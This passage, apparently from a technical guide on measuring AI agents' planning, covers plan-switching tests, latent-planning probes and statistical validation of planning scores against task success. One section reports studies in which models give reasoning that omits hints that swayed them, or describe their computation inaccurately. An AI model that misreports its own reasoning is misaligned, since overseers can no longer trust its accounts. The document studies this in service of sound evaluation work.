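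None of the compaction methods left the decision itself in the agent's prompt, but text that followed from it seems to have helped the agent keep its approach. Right after forming the idea, the agent had written that it would check how extensions connect to Pi's interface. In the version without access to old reasoning, 28 runs quoted or paraphrased that sentence, and 21 of them (75%) kept the approach, compared with 19 of the other 42 (45%).

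The strongest predictor of keeping the approach was whether the agent had mentioned it before rereading the code that handles copying. Across all the compaction methods tested with Qwen, agents that had already mentioned the approach kept it in 65 of 76 runs (86%). Agents that reread the code without having mentioned the approach kept it in 38 of 86 runs (44%). Agents that neither mentioned it nor reread the code kept it in none of 34 runs. After reading the same lines of code, some agents concluded that the approach would work and others that it couldn't.

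Searching for the original plan also worked if the agent did it early. In six runs with the full method, the search tool returned the original plan. In five of them, the agent adopted the plan at once and kept to its approach. In the sixth, the agent searched only after it had reread the code and settled on a different approach.

The agent had resolved its doubts about the approach before compaction, but the model wrote without qualification in 26 of the 35 summaries that the approach was impossible. When GPT-6.1 Terra continued the same session, it kept the approach in none of the 20 runs with a summary, compared with 14 of the 20 runs that kept the agent's messages word for word but gave no access to its old reasoning.

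These results come from a single session, so the percentages may be quite different elsewhere. Compaction also removed tool results and much else along with the plan. The researchers didn't control which runs mentioned the idea before rereading the code, so the gap between 86% and 44% may partly reflect more careful work in the runs that did. Still, the 38 runs in the second group built what the original plan had proposed without having mentioned it before they reread the code, so even an unusual match between plan and action can have another cause.

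### A minimal protocol

A basic test needs a decision where either option is reasonable, such as whether to look first at the code that reads dates or the code that draws the calendar page. The evaluator can then proceed as follows:

1. **Write two opposed plans.** They should be identical except for the priority, so that one puts the date-reading code first and the other the page-drawing code.
2. **Add a no-plan condition.** Start all three conditions from the same saved state, with the same tools and limits. If there is money for a fourth, use neutral text of similar length.
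3. **Repeat every condition.** Three runs of each per task is a reasonable minimum. With 20 tasks and three conditions, that makes 180 short runs. Shuffle lists as usual, but use the same orders in every condition.
4. **Keep every outcome.** Li and colleagues used eight categories: A, B, both at once, another lookup, an error, a reply without a tool call, an attempt to change something, and running out of steps. All of them belong in the denominator.
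5. **Report both kinds of effect.** Give the share of each outcome in each condition, the switching effect, the removal effect for both plans, and how often identical runs disagreed. Average the repeats within each task first.

Suppose the agent opens the date-reading code first in 90% of runs with the A plan, 80% with no plan and 10% with the B plan. The switching effect is 80 points and the removal effect is 10, so the agent follows the plan's priority but would usually make the same choice without a plan. If the three figures were 82%, 80% and 78%, the plan would have made little or no difference to this choice, even though most runs with the A plan matched it.

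To test plans the agent writes itself, the evaluator can ask for perhaps ten plans from the same saved state and group them by what they put first. Fresh runs can then start with one plan from each group instead of the handwritten pair. The two plans will differ in more than their priority, so it's better to repeat this with several from each group. If all ten put the date-reading code first, the evaluator will have to edit one by hand to create an opposing plan, and treat a small effect with caution.

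## Comparing stated plans with planning inside the model

Replacing an agent's written plan with a different one can show that the text affects its actions, but not that the text describes how the model chose them. A written plan may leave out what influenced the choice, and a model may prepare for later steps without writing anything.

In a small example from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the size of the answer, another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is a correct way to add but not the one it had used.

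### How often stated reasoning leaves something out

Researchers often test whether stated reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a question. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models, first without a hint and then with each of six hints toward the same wrong answer. One hint was a claim that a Stanford professor believed the answer, and another was a claim that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

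Young analyzed 10,276 such switches, using Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. It did in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across models, it was 79.4% for hints that cited a stolen answer key but only 35.5% for hints that cited the model's own earlier answer.

These percentages are rough. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other judges, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under that method, with 98.9%, but seventh under Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts, with 68.3%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study but only 39% in an earlier one by Yanda Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that the scores differ because the new hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the model may have changed.

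What an evaluator finds also depends on which text they read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its visible answer, and in 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither. If the provider had hidden the reasoning, an evaluator reading only the answers would have found the hint in about a third of cases.

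*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the hint test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a hint might lead a model to reconsider an option and find reasons that it then reports accurately. Planted hints are also artificial, but *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites evidence of unfaithful reasoning without them. Some models answer "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, which suggests that they chose "yes" first and then produced reasons for it.

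*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between correct answers and faithful reasoning across models and datasets. Task difficulty may be a better predictor of faithfulness. According to research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, but models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

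All these studies concern explanations of answers. A plan is easier to check in one respect, because it describes actions that haven't happened yet. If the calendar agent writes that it will reproduce the crash before editing, and then does so, the plan correctly described the agent's actions. The plan may still have left out the real reason for them, perhaps that the agent recognized the repository from training. That omission matters a lot for understanding why the agent chose the plan, but much less for measuring whether the agent followed it.

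### Two tests for planning inside a model

A model that argues for a hinted answer must have represented that answer before it wrote the argument. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) counts this as evidence of planning without a written plan. Researchers look for such planning directly in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token.

Being able to read a future word from a model's activations isn't enough to show that the model planned it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Its later output would be easy to predict from its current state, but it needs no plan to continue the series.

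In August 2025, Nainani, Watts and colleagues, in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, proposed a stricter definition. They break the activations into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognizable word or idea. Suppose the model is about to write token y_n and will later write y_m. A feature counts as planning for y_m if it passes two tests:

1. **Future-token encoding.** The feature is active before the model writes y_n, and y_m is among the tokens it promotes most strongly.
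2. **Precursor influence.** If the researchers suppress the feature and let the model continue, y_n changes, at least one token between y_n and y_m changes, and y_m no longer appears.

If suppressing the feature matters only just before y_m, the model is improvising.

Nainani and colleagues applied the tests to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. In one task, the model had to write code to sort a list of pairs by their second value. Its solution contained a comma, followed by an instruction ending in `x[1]`, where the 1 selects the second value. A feature for "1" was active before the model wrote the comma. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, never wrote the 1, and failed the task.

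The tests covered 60 programming tasks that the model could solve. The model planned in 13 and improvised in 11, and the method couldn't classify the other 36. In some unclear cases, the later token already appeared in the prompt, so the feature might have reflected reading rather than planning. In others, suppressing the feature produced nonsense. The model may therefore have planned in as few as 22% of the tasks or as many as 82%.

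### Planning a rhyme

Nainani and colleagues also gave Gemma-2-2B a line of verse that Lindsey and colleagues had used with Claude 3.5 Haiku: "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "rabbit", the line ended in "a powerful habit", so the planned word had also shaped the words before it.

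Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but its features for "habit" had an effect only at the last word. Both models produced a rhyme, and the two lines don't show that one model planned its rhyme and the other improvised.

Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. When they inserted a feature for a new word into 25 poems, the model ended the line with that word in 70% of cases. However, their tracing method is laborious and gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

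At ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Maar and colleagues presented simpler measures. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they record its activations at the end of many lines with each rhyme, then add the following to its activations at the end of a new line:

s = 1.5 × (average for the new rhyme − average for the old rhyme).

If the next line ends in the new rhyme, the model had stored information about the rhyme in advance, which the researchers call forward planning. Backward planning means choosing the intermediate words to suit the rhyme. To measure backward planning, the researchers delete the first line and the last word of the second, then have the model fill in the missing word. If the model still chooses the rhyming word more often than chance, the intermediate words were leading toward it.

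Maar and colleagues found both kinds of planning in 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and concluded that such planning is universal. But the only position where steering worked in every model was the last word of the first line, and a model has to represent that word's sound to rhyme with it, whether or not it plans ahead. Changing the activations there may be much like changing the word itself.

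The line break is a better place to look for a plan. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers that read information from activations. The probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest models of three families. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations there with those from a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, in up to 63% of attempts on five pairs of poems. The other models, including Llama-3.1-70B, relied on the original rhyming word throughout and apparently didn't use the information at the line break.

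*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* also found little backward planning in rhymes. Steering the larger Qwen-3 models toward a new rhyme produced it in about 40% of cases, but the words leading up to it didn't make that rhyme more likely. Qwen-3 14B did plan over a shorter distance. Features for "accountant" caused it to write "an" rather than "a" just before that word.

### A model in a maze

In February 2026, Arghal and colleagues studied a task closer to an agent's work. They had gpt-oss-20b move through each of 300 grids ten times, with sizes from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells. The model could see the whole grid, so a program could work out the best moves from every cell.

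The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on grids without inner walls to 66.6% in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. Arghal and colleagues took this as evidence that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

They then used a probe to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid. The probe identified about 75% of cells correctly and placed the agent and the goal within two cells of their true positions on average, but it often missed walls. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the reconstructed map, so the model may have been pursuing the goal with a faulty map. This is fairly weak evidence, though, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so many wrong moves will be right on an inaccurate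 map by chance. Overall, the model's choices matched the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed map (about 87% against 82.5%).

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves from its activations, once before the model reasoned in text and once afterward. The probe's accuracy on the first move rose from 41.5% to 66.5% after reasoning, but for sequences of five or more moves, the activations from before the reasoning were more informative. The accuracy of the map also fell after reasoning, from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's focus from the wider layout to its next move. It's also possible that the model no longer needed to hold the route in those activations because it had written the route down.

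Even before reasoning, the probe got the first five moves right in only 7.3% of runs. Guessing at random among four directions would be right 0.1% of the time, which is a weak baseline. If the route led only down and to the right, guessing between those two directions would be right 3.1% of the time (0.5⁵). A stronger baseline would predict the moves from the positions of the agent and the goal alone.

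The researchers also couldn't show that the model used the information the probes had decoded. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the positions where the probes worked, had no effect on the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in all layers at once, and only at the tokens that described the grid or came just before the model's answer.

### How long a written plan leaves a trace

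In the June 2026 study described earlier, Mehta and Datta replayed the same runs to Llama-3.1-70B with and without its plan. The difference in activations shrank to about a quarter of its size from the first action after the plan to the second. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it shrank faster, from 0.382 to 0.068.

This doesn't show that the agent forgot its plan after one action. By the second action, the agent's own messages may have put parts of the plan back into both histories. The histories also share more text with every step, so they would probably grow more alike even if the plan still mattered.

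Mehta and Datta list several controls that could isolate the effect of the plan's content. Besides filler of the same length, an evaluator could use a shuffled plan, a reworded plan, and a plan with parts removed. If a plan with its steps shuffled changed the activations as much as the real one, the order of the steps would contribute little to the effect. They also recommend an experiment in which both versions of the agent see the plan and only one loses it later.

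In 31 runs that an LLM judge rated as poorly aligned with the plan, the difference in activations fell below 0.05 an average of 4.45 steps before the agent first departed from the plan. This is weak evidence that the drop is an early warning, because the difference shrinks quickly in most runs and would probably have fallen below 0.05 before the first departure even if the two were unrelated. Steering the model along the measured direction also failed to improve the agent. Its success rate went from 54.7% to 56.0%, a change well within chance, and stronger steering slightly lowered it.

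### What a planning score can claim

None of these studies found a plan for a long task inside a model. The rhymes were about six to eight tokens away, and the maze probe could rarely recover more than a few moves. A coding agent, by contrast, may take hundreds of actions. Most of the models studied are also small or old by late-2026 standards. Signs of planning generally grew stronger with model size, so today's leading models may plan further ahead. Outside evaluators can't easily check this, because the tests require access to activations that providers of closed models keep private.

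Long plans may also be hard to keep entirely internal. In the agent loop, the model chooses each action using activations it computes from the text in its prompt. It can follow an unwritten plan only if that text leads it to the same plan again, whereas it can reread a written one. Hidden plans are still possible, since the same task description could produce the same plan every time.

A measure of expressed planning can support useful claims without settling these questions. An evaluator can report that the calendar agent wrote a workable plan and carried out all four steps in order. With a switching test, the evaluator can also report that changing the plan changed the agent's actions. It doesn't follow from these results that the agent foresaw the whole repair.

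The wording of a result should reflect the difference between stated plans and planning inside the model. "The agent planned in 80 of 100 runs" can be read as a claim about the model's internal computation. "In 80 of 100 runs, the agent wrote that it would reproduce the crash before editing, and did so" describes only what an observer could see.

A high score also can't rule out an unstated aim, since a plan can match all of the agent's actions and still omit the reason for them. Tools for reading activations don't yet solve this problem. In *Would this change your answer?*, they were no better than the transcript alone for explaining the behavior of Qwen3-8B, even when the model reasoned in text.

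## Designing a test against outcome benchmarks

Nobody has a perfect measure of planning to check a planning score against, but evaluators can compare the score with task success, which good planning ought to improve. Success also depends on much besides planning, so a score that matches it more closely isn't always a better measure of planning.

### How closely a score should match success

If a planning score doesn't correlate with success on tasks whose steps depend on one another, it may be mostly noise, or it may measure something that doesn't help with those tasks. A correlation close to 1 would also be a bad sign, because it probably means the outcome influenced the score. Such a score would add almost no information beyond the success rate, and it would have to be low for sound plans that failed because of a broken tool and high for poor plans that succeeded by luck.

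Psychologists have no perfect measure of intelligence or anxiety either. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued that when no single benchmark is adequate, a test needs support from many kinds of evidence. They also warned that a test can match a benchmark too closely. Early intelligence tests used questions that older children answered better than younger ones, but a question that correlated 0.95 with age in an elementary school would be suspect because it would measure little except age.

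An unexpected correlation doesn't identify its own cause. If plan quality is unrelated to success, the judge may be scoring plans badly, the benchmark may be rejecting correct work, or good plans may matter less than people think.

A new measure can become more trustworthy than the one people first checked it against. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which at first had to agree roughly with people's sense of hot and cold. People came to trust it over touch because its readings were repeatable and fitted other regularities, such as melting points. A planning score would need a similar record before anyone should trust it over a success rate.

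No particular correlation is the right target, but the evaluator can write down a prediction before looking at the results, such as a moderate correlation on repairs like the calendar bug and almost none on four unrelated chores.

### Agreement with other measures

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the psychologists' terms to language-model benchmarks. A test has content validity if it covers all the important parts of what it is meant to measure. A planning score based only on the order of actions would not meet this standard, because it ignores whether the agent replans sensibly or notices that a goal is impossible. Criterion validity is how closely the score is related to an outside result, here task success. Comparing the score with other measures provides convergent and discriminant evidence.

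Convergent evidence is agreement between different ways of measuring the same thing. Discriminant evidence shows that a score doesn't agree too closely with measures of something else. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed collecting both by measuring several traits with several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. In one of their examples, schoolchildren rated their classmates, and the ratings for courtesy correlated at 0.74 with the ratings for honesty but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings apparently reflected a general opinion of each child more than courtesy itself.

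An LLM judge's score for plan quality should correlate more strongly with a program's score for the order of actions than with the judge's own score for writing style. If the correlations are 0.20 with the program and 0.70 with writing style, the judge is probably rewarding good prose. Agreement between two judges that use the same rubric is much weaker evidence than agreement with the program, because the judges may share mistakes, and Campbell and Fiske would call it closer to reliability than to validity.

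LLM judges do seem to affect benchmark rankings in this way. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Whether two benchmarks both used an LLM judge was a better predictor of how similar their rankings were than whether they claimed to measure the same thing. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks were also about as similar to rankings on knowledge benchmarks as they were to one another.

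That last result may partly reflect general ability, because a strong model tends to do well on everything and Desai and colleagues didn't adjust for this. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the "capabilities" researchers extract from benchmark scores with standard methods often stand in for model size. A planning score could have the same flaw. Suppose that, across models, planning and success have a correlation of 0.50, but each has a correlation of 0.70 with a test of general knowledge. The correlation that remains after adjusting for knowledge is

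(0.50 − 0.70 × 0.70) / √[(1 − 0.70²)(1 − 0.70²)] = 0.01 / 0.51 ≈ 0.02.

Nearly all of the apparent link between planning and success would then come from general ability.

### Whether planning is one ability

Two sound planning measures may disagree, because planning may be more than one ability. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (July 2026) investigated this in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, using ACPBench-Hard, a set of questions about formal planning problems. They gave models from three open-weight families 130 questions of each of eight kinds. The models answered directly, after reasoning in text, or as agents with scratch files for tracking a search.

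The researchers used item response theory, which educators developed to separate the ability of a student from the difficulty of a question. If planning is one ability, the chance that model i answers question j correctly is

P = σ(θᵢ − bⱼ),

where θᵢ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the question's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If planning takes two abilities and a correct answer needs both, the chance becomes

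P = σ(θᵢ₁ − bⱼ₁) × σ(θᵢ₂ − bⱼ₂).

A model with a 90% chance of getting the first part right and a 20% chance of getting the second part right would answer correctly 18% of the time. Improving on the first part alone could never raise that above 20%.

The second formula gave the best balance between accuracy and simplicity. A version in which strength in one ability could make up for weakness in the other did worse than a formula with one ability. The second formula's advantage over the one-ability formula was modest. It correctly predicted 86.1% of the answers the researchers had held back, compared with 84.7%.

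Huang and colleagues call the first ability operational reasoning, which means working out which actions are possible and what they change. In the earlier server task, an agent uses it to see that it can't switch off server B while B has a load. The second, structural enumeration, means working out which situations are reachable and what every successful plan must pass through. An agent would use it to see that batch 2 has to leave B in any successful plan. Larger models and written reasoning improved operational reasoning but barely changed structural enumeration.

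An experiment supports the distinction. Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered 56.9% of questions about whether a situation was reachable when it used ordinary written reasoning, and 70.0% when the researchers gave it a complete list of reachable situations. The list raised the estimate of the model's second ability but had no clear effect on the first. This is stronger evidence than correlations, although a complete list also gives the model much of the answer.

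None of the models had more than 27 billion parameters, and they answered questions instead of carrying out long tasks, so the results don't show that the plans and actions of leading agents divide in the same way. They are still a good reason to report the parts of a planning score separately, since an average could hide a weakness that limits the agent.

### How difficulty can reverse a result

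Agents may plan more on hard tasks, which they also fail more often. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) notes that difficulty can affect both success rates and the strategies agents use. This makes difficulty a confounder, a shared influence that can create or hide a link between planning and success.

Here is an invented example with 200 runs:

| Tasks | Success with planning | Success without planning |
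|---|---|---|
| Easy | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Hard | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All | 59 of 100 (59%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

Planned runs succeed more often than unplanned runs on both easy and hard tasks but much less often overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Most planned runs were on hard tasks and most unplanned runs on easy ones, so the overall rates in the bottom row mainly reflect task difficulty. If both groups had an equal mix of easy and hard tasks, the success rate would be 72.5% with planning and 65% without.

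The relationship between run length and success can reverse when the comparison is limited to tasks that only some agents solve. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analyzed 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But on the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6. Hard tasks take more steps whether or not the agent succeeds, which explains at least part of why failed runs were longer overall.

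The second comparison is also confounded, because it holds the task constant but not the agent. Stronger agents may both succeed more often and take more steps. Holding both constant requires comparing several runs of the same agent on the same task, but Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run per agent and task.

Run length can distort a planning score. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), which reviews a contest for AI agents, reports a correlation of about −0.36 between number of steps and success over 56 runs. On that data, any score that penalizes long runs would tend to correlate with success, even if it didn't measure planning.

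### Links built into the score

Suppose a coding agent crashes after reading a few files. The run fails and lacks the reproduction, patch and validation phases. Liu and colleagues' compliance formula gives it 1/4 for coverage, 1/4 for order and 1 for having no unplanned phases, for an overall score of (1/16)^(1/3), or about 0.40. The crash lowers both the compliance score and the success rate, so the two agree for a reason unrelated to planning.

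A few such runs can produce a strong correlation. Suppose 80 of 100 runs go through all four phases and 60 of those succeed, while the other 20 crash after reading. The correlation between compliance and success is then 0.61. But every run that finished had perfect compliance, so the data contain no evidence about whether following the plan helped.

The evaluator should repeat any run that crashed because of a fault in the test setup. For the remaining runs, it helps to calculate the correlation with and without those that ended early. Dropping them could hide a real effect, since bad planning may be why an agent ran out of steps. A score based only on the initial plan, or on a fixed number of early actions, is mostly unaffected by early endings.

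The rules for ending a run can also create a link between its length and its outcome. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that failed runs were longer than successful ones on three of its four sets of tasks. On the fourth, failed runs were shorter, which the paper attributes to a rule that ends a round as soon as the model does anything other than call a tool.

Other links between plan scores and outcome scores come from the scoring method. If the same LLM judge grades both the plan and the result, a persuasive agent may get high marks for both. A score based on resemblance to successful runs, like the one in *AgentLens*, also partly agrees with success by construction. The evaluator can limit this by building the reference routes from one set of runs and scoring a different set.

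### Noise and the number of tasks

Even without these problems, noise in the scores or outcomes makes a real relationship look weaker. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), researchers ran six agent configurations ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. An agent's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run.

One way to express the reliability of outcomes is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in success that comes from differences between tasks:

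ICC = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance between repeated runs of a task).

The reliability of a single run is 1 if an agent always gets the same result on a given task, and 0 if the tasks don't differ and all the variation is chance. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools. *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery, reports 0.45 to 0.69 for four agents. An assumed reliability of 0.70 is therefore somewhat high for a single run.

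The effect of noise on a correlation is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the outcome).

Suppose the true correlation is 0.30 and the score reliability is 0.63, about what Agent GPA's plan-quality judge achieved at first. With an outcome reliability of 0.70, the observed correlation would be 0.30 × √(0.63 × 0.70), or about 0.20. With an outcome reliability of 0.45, the lowest figure from *Unsatz*, it would be 0.16. The 0.63 covers only the judge's inconsistency when it rescores the same run. If the agent's plans also vary in quality between runs, the reliability of its score for a task will be lower.

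Averaging repeated measurements makes them more reliable. The average of k equally reliable measurements has a reliability of kr / [1 + (k − 1)r], where r is the reliability of one. Averaging five measurements of each kind raises the score's reliability from 0.63 to 0.89 and the outcome's from 0.70 to 0.92, so the observed correlation would be about 0.27. The evaluator should also keep the results of individual runs, because if an agent succeeds on the runs where it plans well and fails on the others, averaging removes the effect of interest.

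A small correlation also takes many tasks to detect. The usual standard is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant result (at the 5% level) if the correlation is real. The number of independent tasks this requires is roughly

n = 3 + (2.80 / artanh r)²,

where r is the correlation the evaluator expects to observe and artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, a function on most scientific calculators.

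Oota and colleagues used 134 ALFWorld tasks, which gives 80% power only for correlations of about 0.24 or more. Detecting a correlation of 0.15 with the same power takes about 346 tasks. Noisy measures raise the number further because they weaken the observed correlation. A true correlation of 0.30 would take 85 tasks to detect with perfect measures, but nearly 200 if noise reduces it to 0.20. A study with 134 tasks that finds no significant correlation may therefore have missed a real one.

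Running the 134 tasks three times gives 402 runs, but repeated runs of the same task are not independent. Comparisons across models have even less statistical power, because each model contributes only one data point. With 19 agents, a study would have 80% power to detect only correlations of about 0.60 or more.

When the total number of runs is limited, adding new tasks usually helps more than repeating the same ones. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs, in which the variance between tasks is five times the variance between repeats. Running 100 tasks four times each, instead of 10 tasks 40 times each, lowers the standard error of the success rate by 68%.

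### Equal attempts and equal compute

Planning often makes an agent use more computation, and the extra computation alone may improve its results. Suppose an agent solves 55% of tasks with a plan and 40% without one, but the planned runs cost twice as much. For the same money, it could make two attempts without a plan. If the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed on 64% of tasks (1 − 0.6²). Planning would be the worse use of the money, provided someone could tell which attempt had worked.

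In experiments by Oota and colleagues, most of the apparent benefit of having several planning modes could have come from having several attempts. They ran every ALFWorld task in each mode and counted how often at least one mode succeeded. Leaving out the search mode, this happened on 89.8% of tasks for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 84.3% for Qwen3.6-35B and 78.1% for Gemma-4-26B, which is 6 to 18 points above the best of the three remaining modes. When they retried the hierarchical mode three times instead, success was higher still, at 96.3%, 89.6% and 81.3%. The gain from combining modes therefore may not mean that different tasks need different kinds of plan.

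In search mode, the agent carries out several candidate plans and a judge picks the best run. The comparison excludes this mode because it had a larger budget. DeepSeek succeeded 91.8% of the time with search and 84.0% with hierarchical plans, but that difference can't show which kind of planning is better.

Agents with the same step limit can do different amounts of work. In *DeployBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can get research software running, Grok 4.20 averaged 10.4 commands per task, but those commands contained an average of 115.3 separate operations. The evaluator should therefore compare tokens, cost or running time as well as steps, and include plan-writing in the totals.

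### The procedure in order

1. Fix the score. Use a small set of practice tasks to settle the rubric, what counts as a planned run, and how to treat runs that end early. Write down the expected result, then leave the score alone. An evaluator who adjusts it after seeing which runs succeeded can produce almost any correlation.

2. Repeat the runs. Five per task is a reasonable start. Give every condition the same budget, and have people or a program score the plans without seeing the outcomes.

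3. Compare within tasks, then across models. Suppose an agent attempts one task ten times. It plans in six runs and succeeds in four of them (67%), and it succeeds in two of the four unplanned runs (50%). The difference for this task is 17 points, which means little by itself but can be averaged with the differences for other tasks. Tasks on which the agent always plans, or never does, can't contribute. Comparing models then shows whether those that plan more also succeed more, but general ability has to be taken into account. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that each agent's habits hardly changed with the size of the fix a task required, so a difference in planning between two agents may just be a difference between two models.

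4. Control for difficulty and length. Estimate a task's difficulty from the success rates of agents that aren't part of the comparison, because using the same runs would put success on both sides of the calculation. Estimates from the task description are no substitute yet. The best ones in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* had a rank correlation of only 0.40 with actual difficulty. Report results with and without the adjustment for length, since a good plan may work by saving steps, and the adjustment would then remove part of its benefit.

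5. Predict results on new tasks. Fit one formula that uses only the model, difficulty and length, and another that adds the planning score, then test both on tasks that played no part in the fitting. For coding agents, these should preferably come from different repositories. The planning score is useful only if it improves the predictions. It may not. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), researchers tried to predict the success of 363 scientific runs from counts of steps, tool calls, errors, revisions and similar features. None of their methods did better than always guessing the more common result, which was right 69.3% of the time.

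6. Intervene on the plan. Improve some plans and damage others, give the agent the same budget with each, and see whether success changes along with the score. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar check for school tests. If coaching raises both test scores and schoolwork, the test is probably measuring something real, but if it raises only the scores, the test is a poor measure. The effect of a better plan should also be largest on tasks whose steps depend on one another. If better plans help just as much on unrelated chores, the agent may be benefiting from something else in the text, such as a clearer description of the task.

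## What comparisons with task success have found

Scores for an agent's plan, or for how closely the agent follows one, have so far been only weakly or inconsistently linked to task success. Changing the program that carries out the plan, or adding advice from a stronger model, has often affected success more. Most of the evidence comes from small or older models, and none of the studies below follows the whole procedure just described.

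### Better plans and better results

Oota and colleagues made the most direct test of plan quality. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B wrote plans for the 134 ALFWorld tasks, and Gemma-4-26B scored each plan from 0 to 3 without access to what the agent did next. They correlated the scores with success for each of the four planning modes, and for an ordinary agent loop with the plan in its prompt, using two seeds.

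The 20 correlations ranged from −0.061 to +0.181 and averaged 0.03. With 134 tasks, a correlation must be larger than about 0.17 to be statistically significant. One of the 20 was, which is about as many as would be expected by chance.

Plan quality may still affect task success, because the scores varied too little to rule it out. DeepSeek's sequential plans averaged 2.84 out of 3, so at least 84% of them got full marks. About 64% of the runs succeeded. If plans with full marks succeeded 67% of the time and the rest, all with a score of 2, succeeded 47% of the time, the 20-point gap would matter a lot in practice, but the correlation would be only 0.15. A study of 134 tasks would miss a correlation that small more often than not.

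There is slight evidence that a link was hidden in this way. Qwen's search plans had the lowest average score (1.94), and so the most room to vary, and they also had the two highest correlations. ALFWorld may also be a poor test of the link, because almost any sensible plan for cleaning a mug is to find it, take it to the sink and wash it, and the hard part may be finding the mug.

The averages for each mode point to another explanation, which is that success depends on how the agent uses the plan:

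| How the agent worked | DeepSeek: plan quality | DeepSeek: success | Qwen: plan quality | Qwen: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop with a plan | 2.84 | 48% | 2.76 | 54% |
| Predefined | 2.75 | 55% | 2.44 | 56% |
| Sequential | 2.84 | 64% | 2.66 | 68% |
| Hierarchical | 2.72 | 85% | 2.82 | 74% |
| Search | 2.53 | 91% | 1.94 | 79% |

DeepSeek's plans for the ordinary loop were as good, on average, as its sequential plans, yet it succeeded 16 points less often with them.

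### Ordinary and matched execution

In the last four rows of that table, a program designed for each mode ran the plan. Oota and colleagues compared these matched programs with the ordinary loop on all four of their benchmarks. The table below gives success rates in percent. "Best ordered mode" is the best of the predefined, sequential and hierarchical modes. In the last column, the agent chose the mode itself.

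| Benchmark | Model | No plan | Plan in prompt | Best ordered mode | Search | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek | 44.0 | 48.0 | 84.0 | 91.8 | 72.1 |
| | Qwen | 53.5 | 54.0 | 71.4 | 79.6 | 66.7 |
| | Gemma | 11.2 | 15.3 | 60.0 | 49.5 | 56.0 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek | 5.8 | 3.8 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| | Qwen | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| | Gemma | 5.1 | 4.3 | 14.7 | 8.6 | 11.3 |
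| SWE-bench | DeepSeek | 38.4 | 36.0 | 44.2 | 40.0 | 41.5 |
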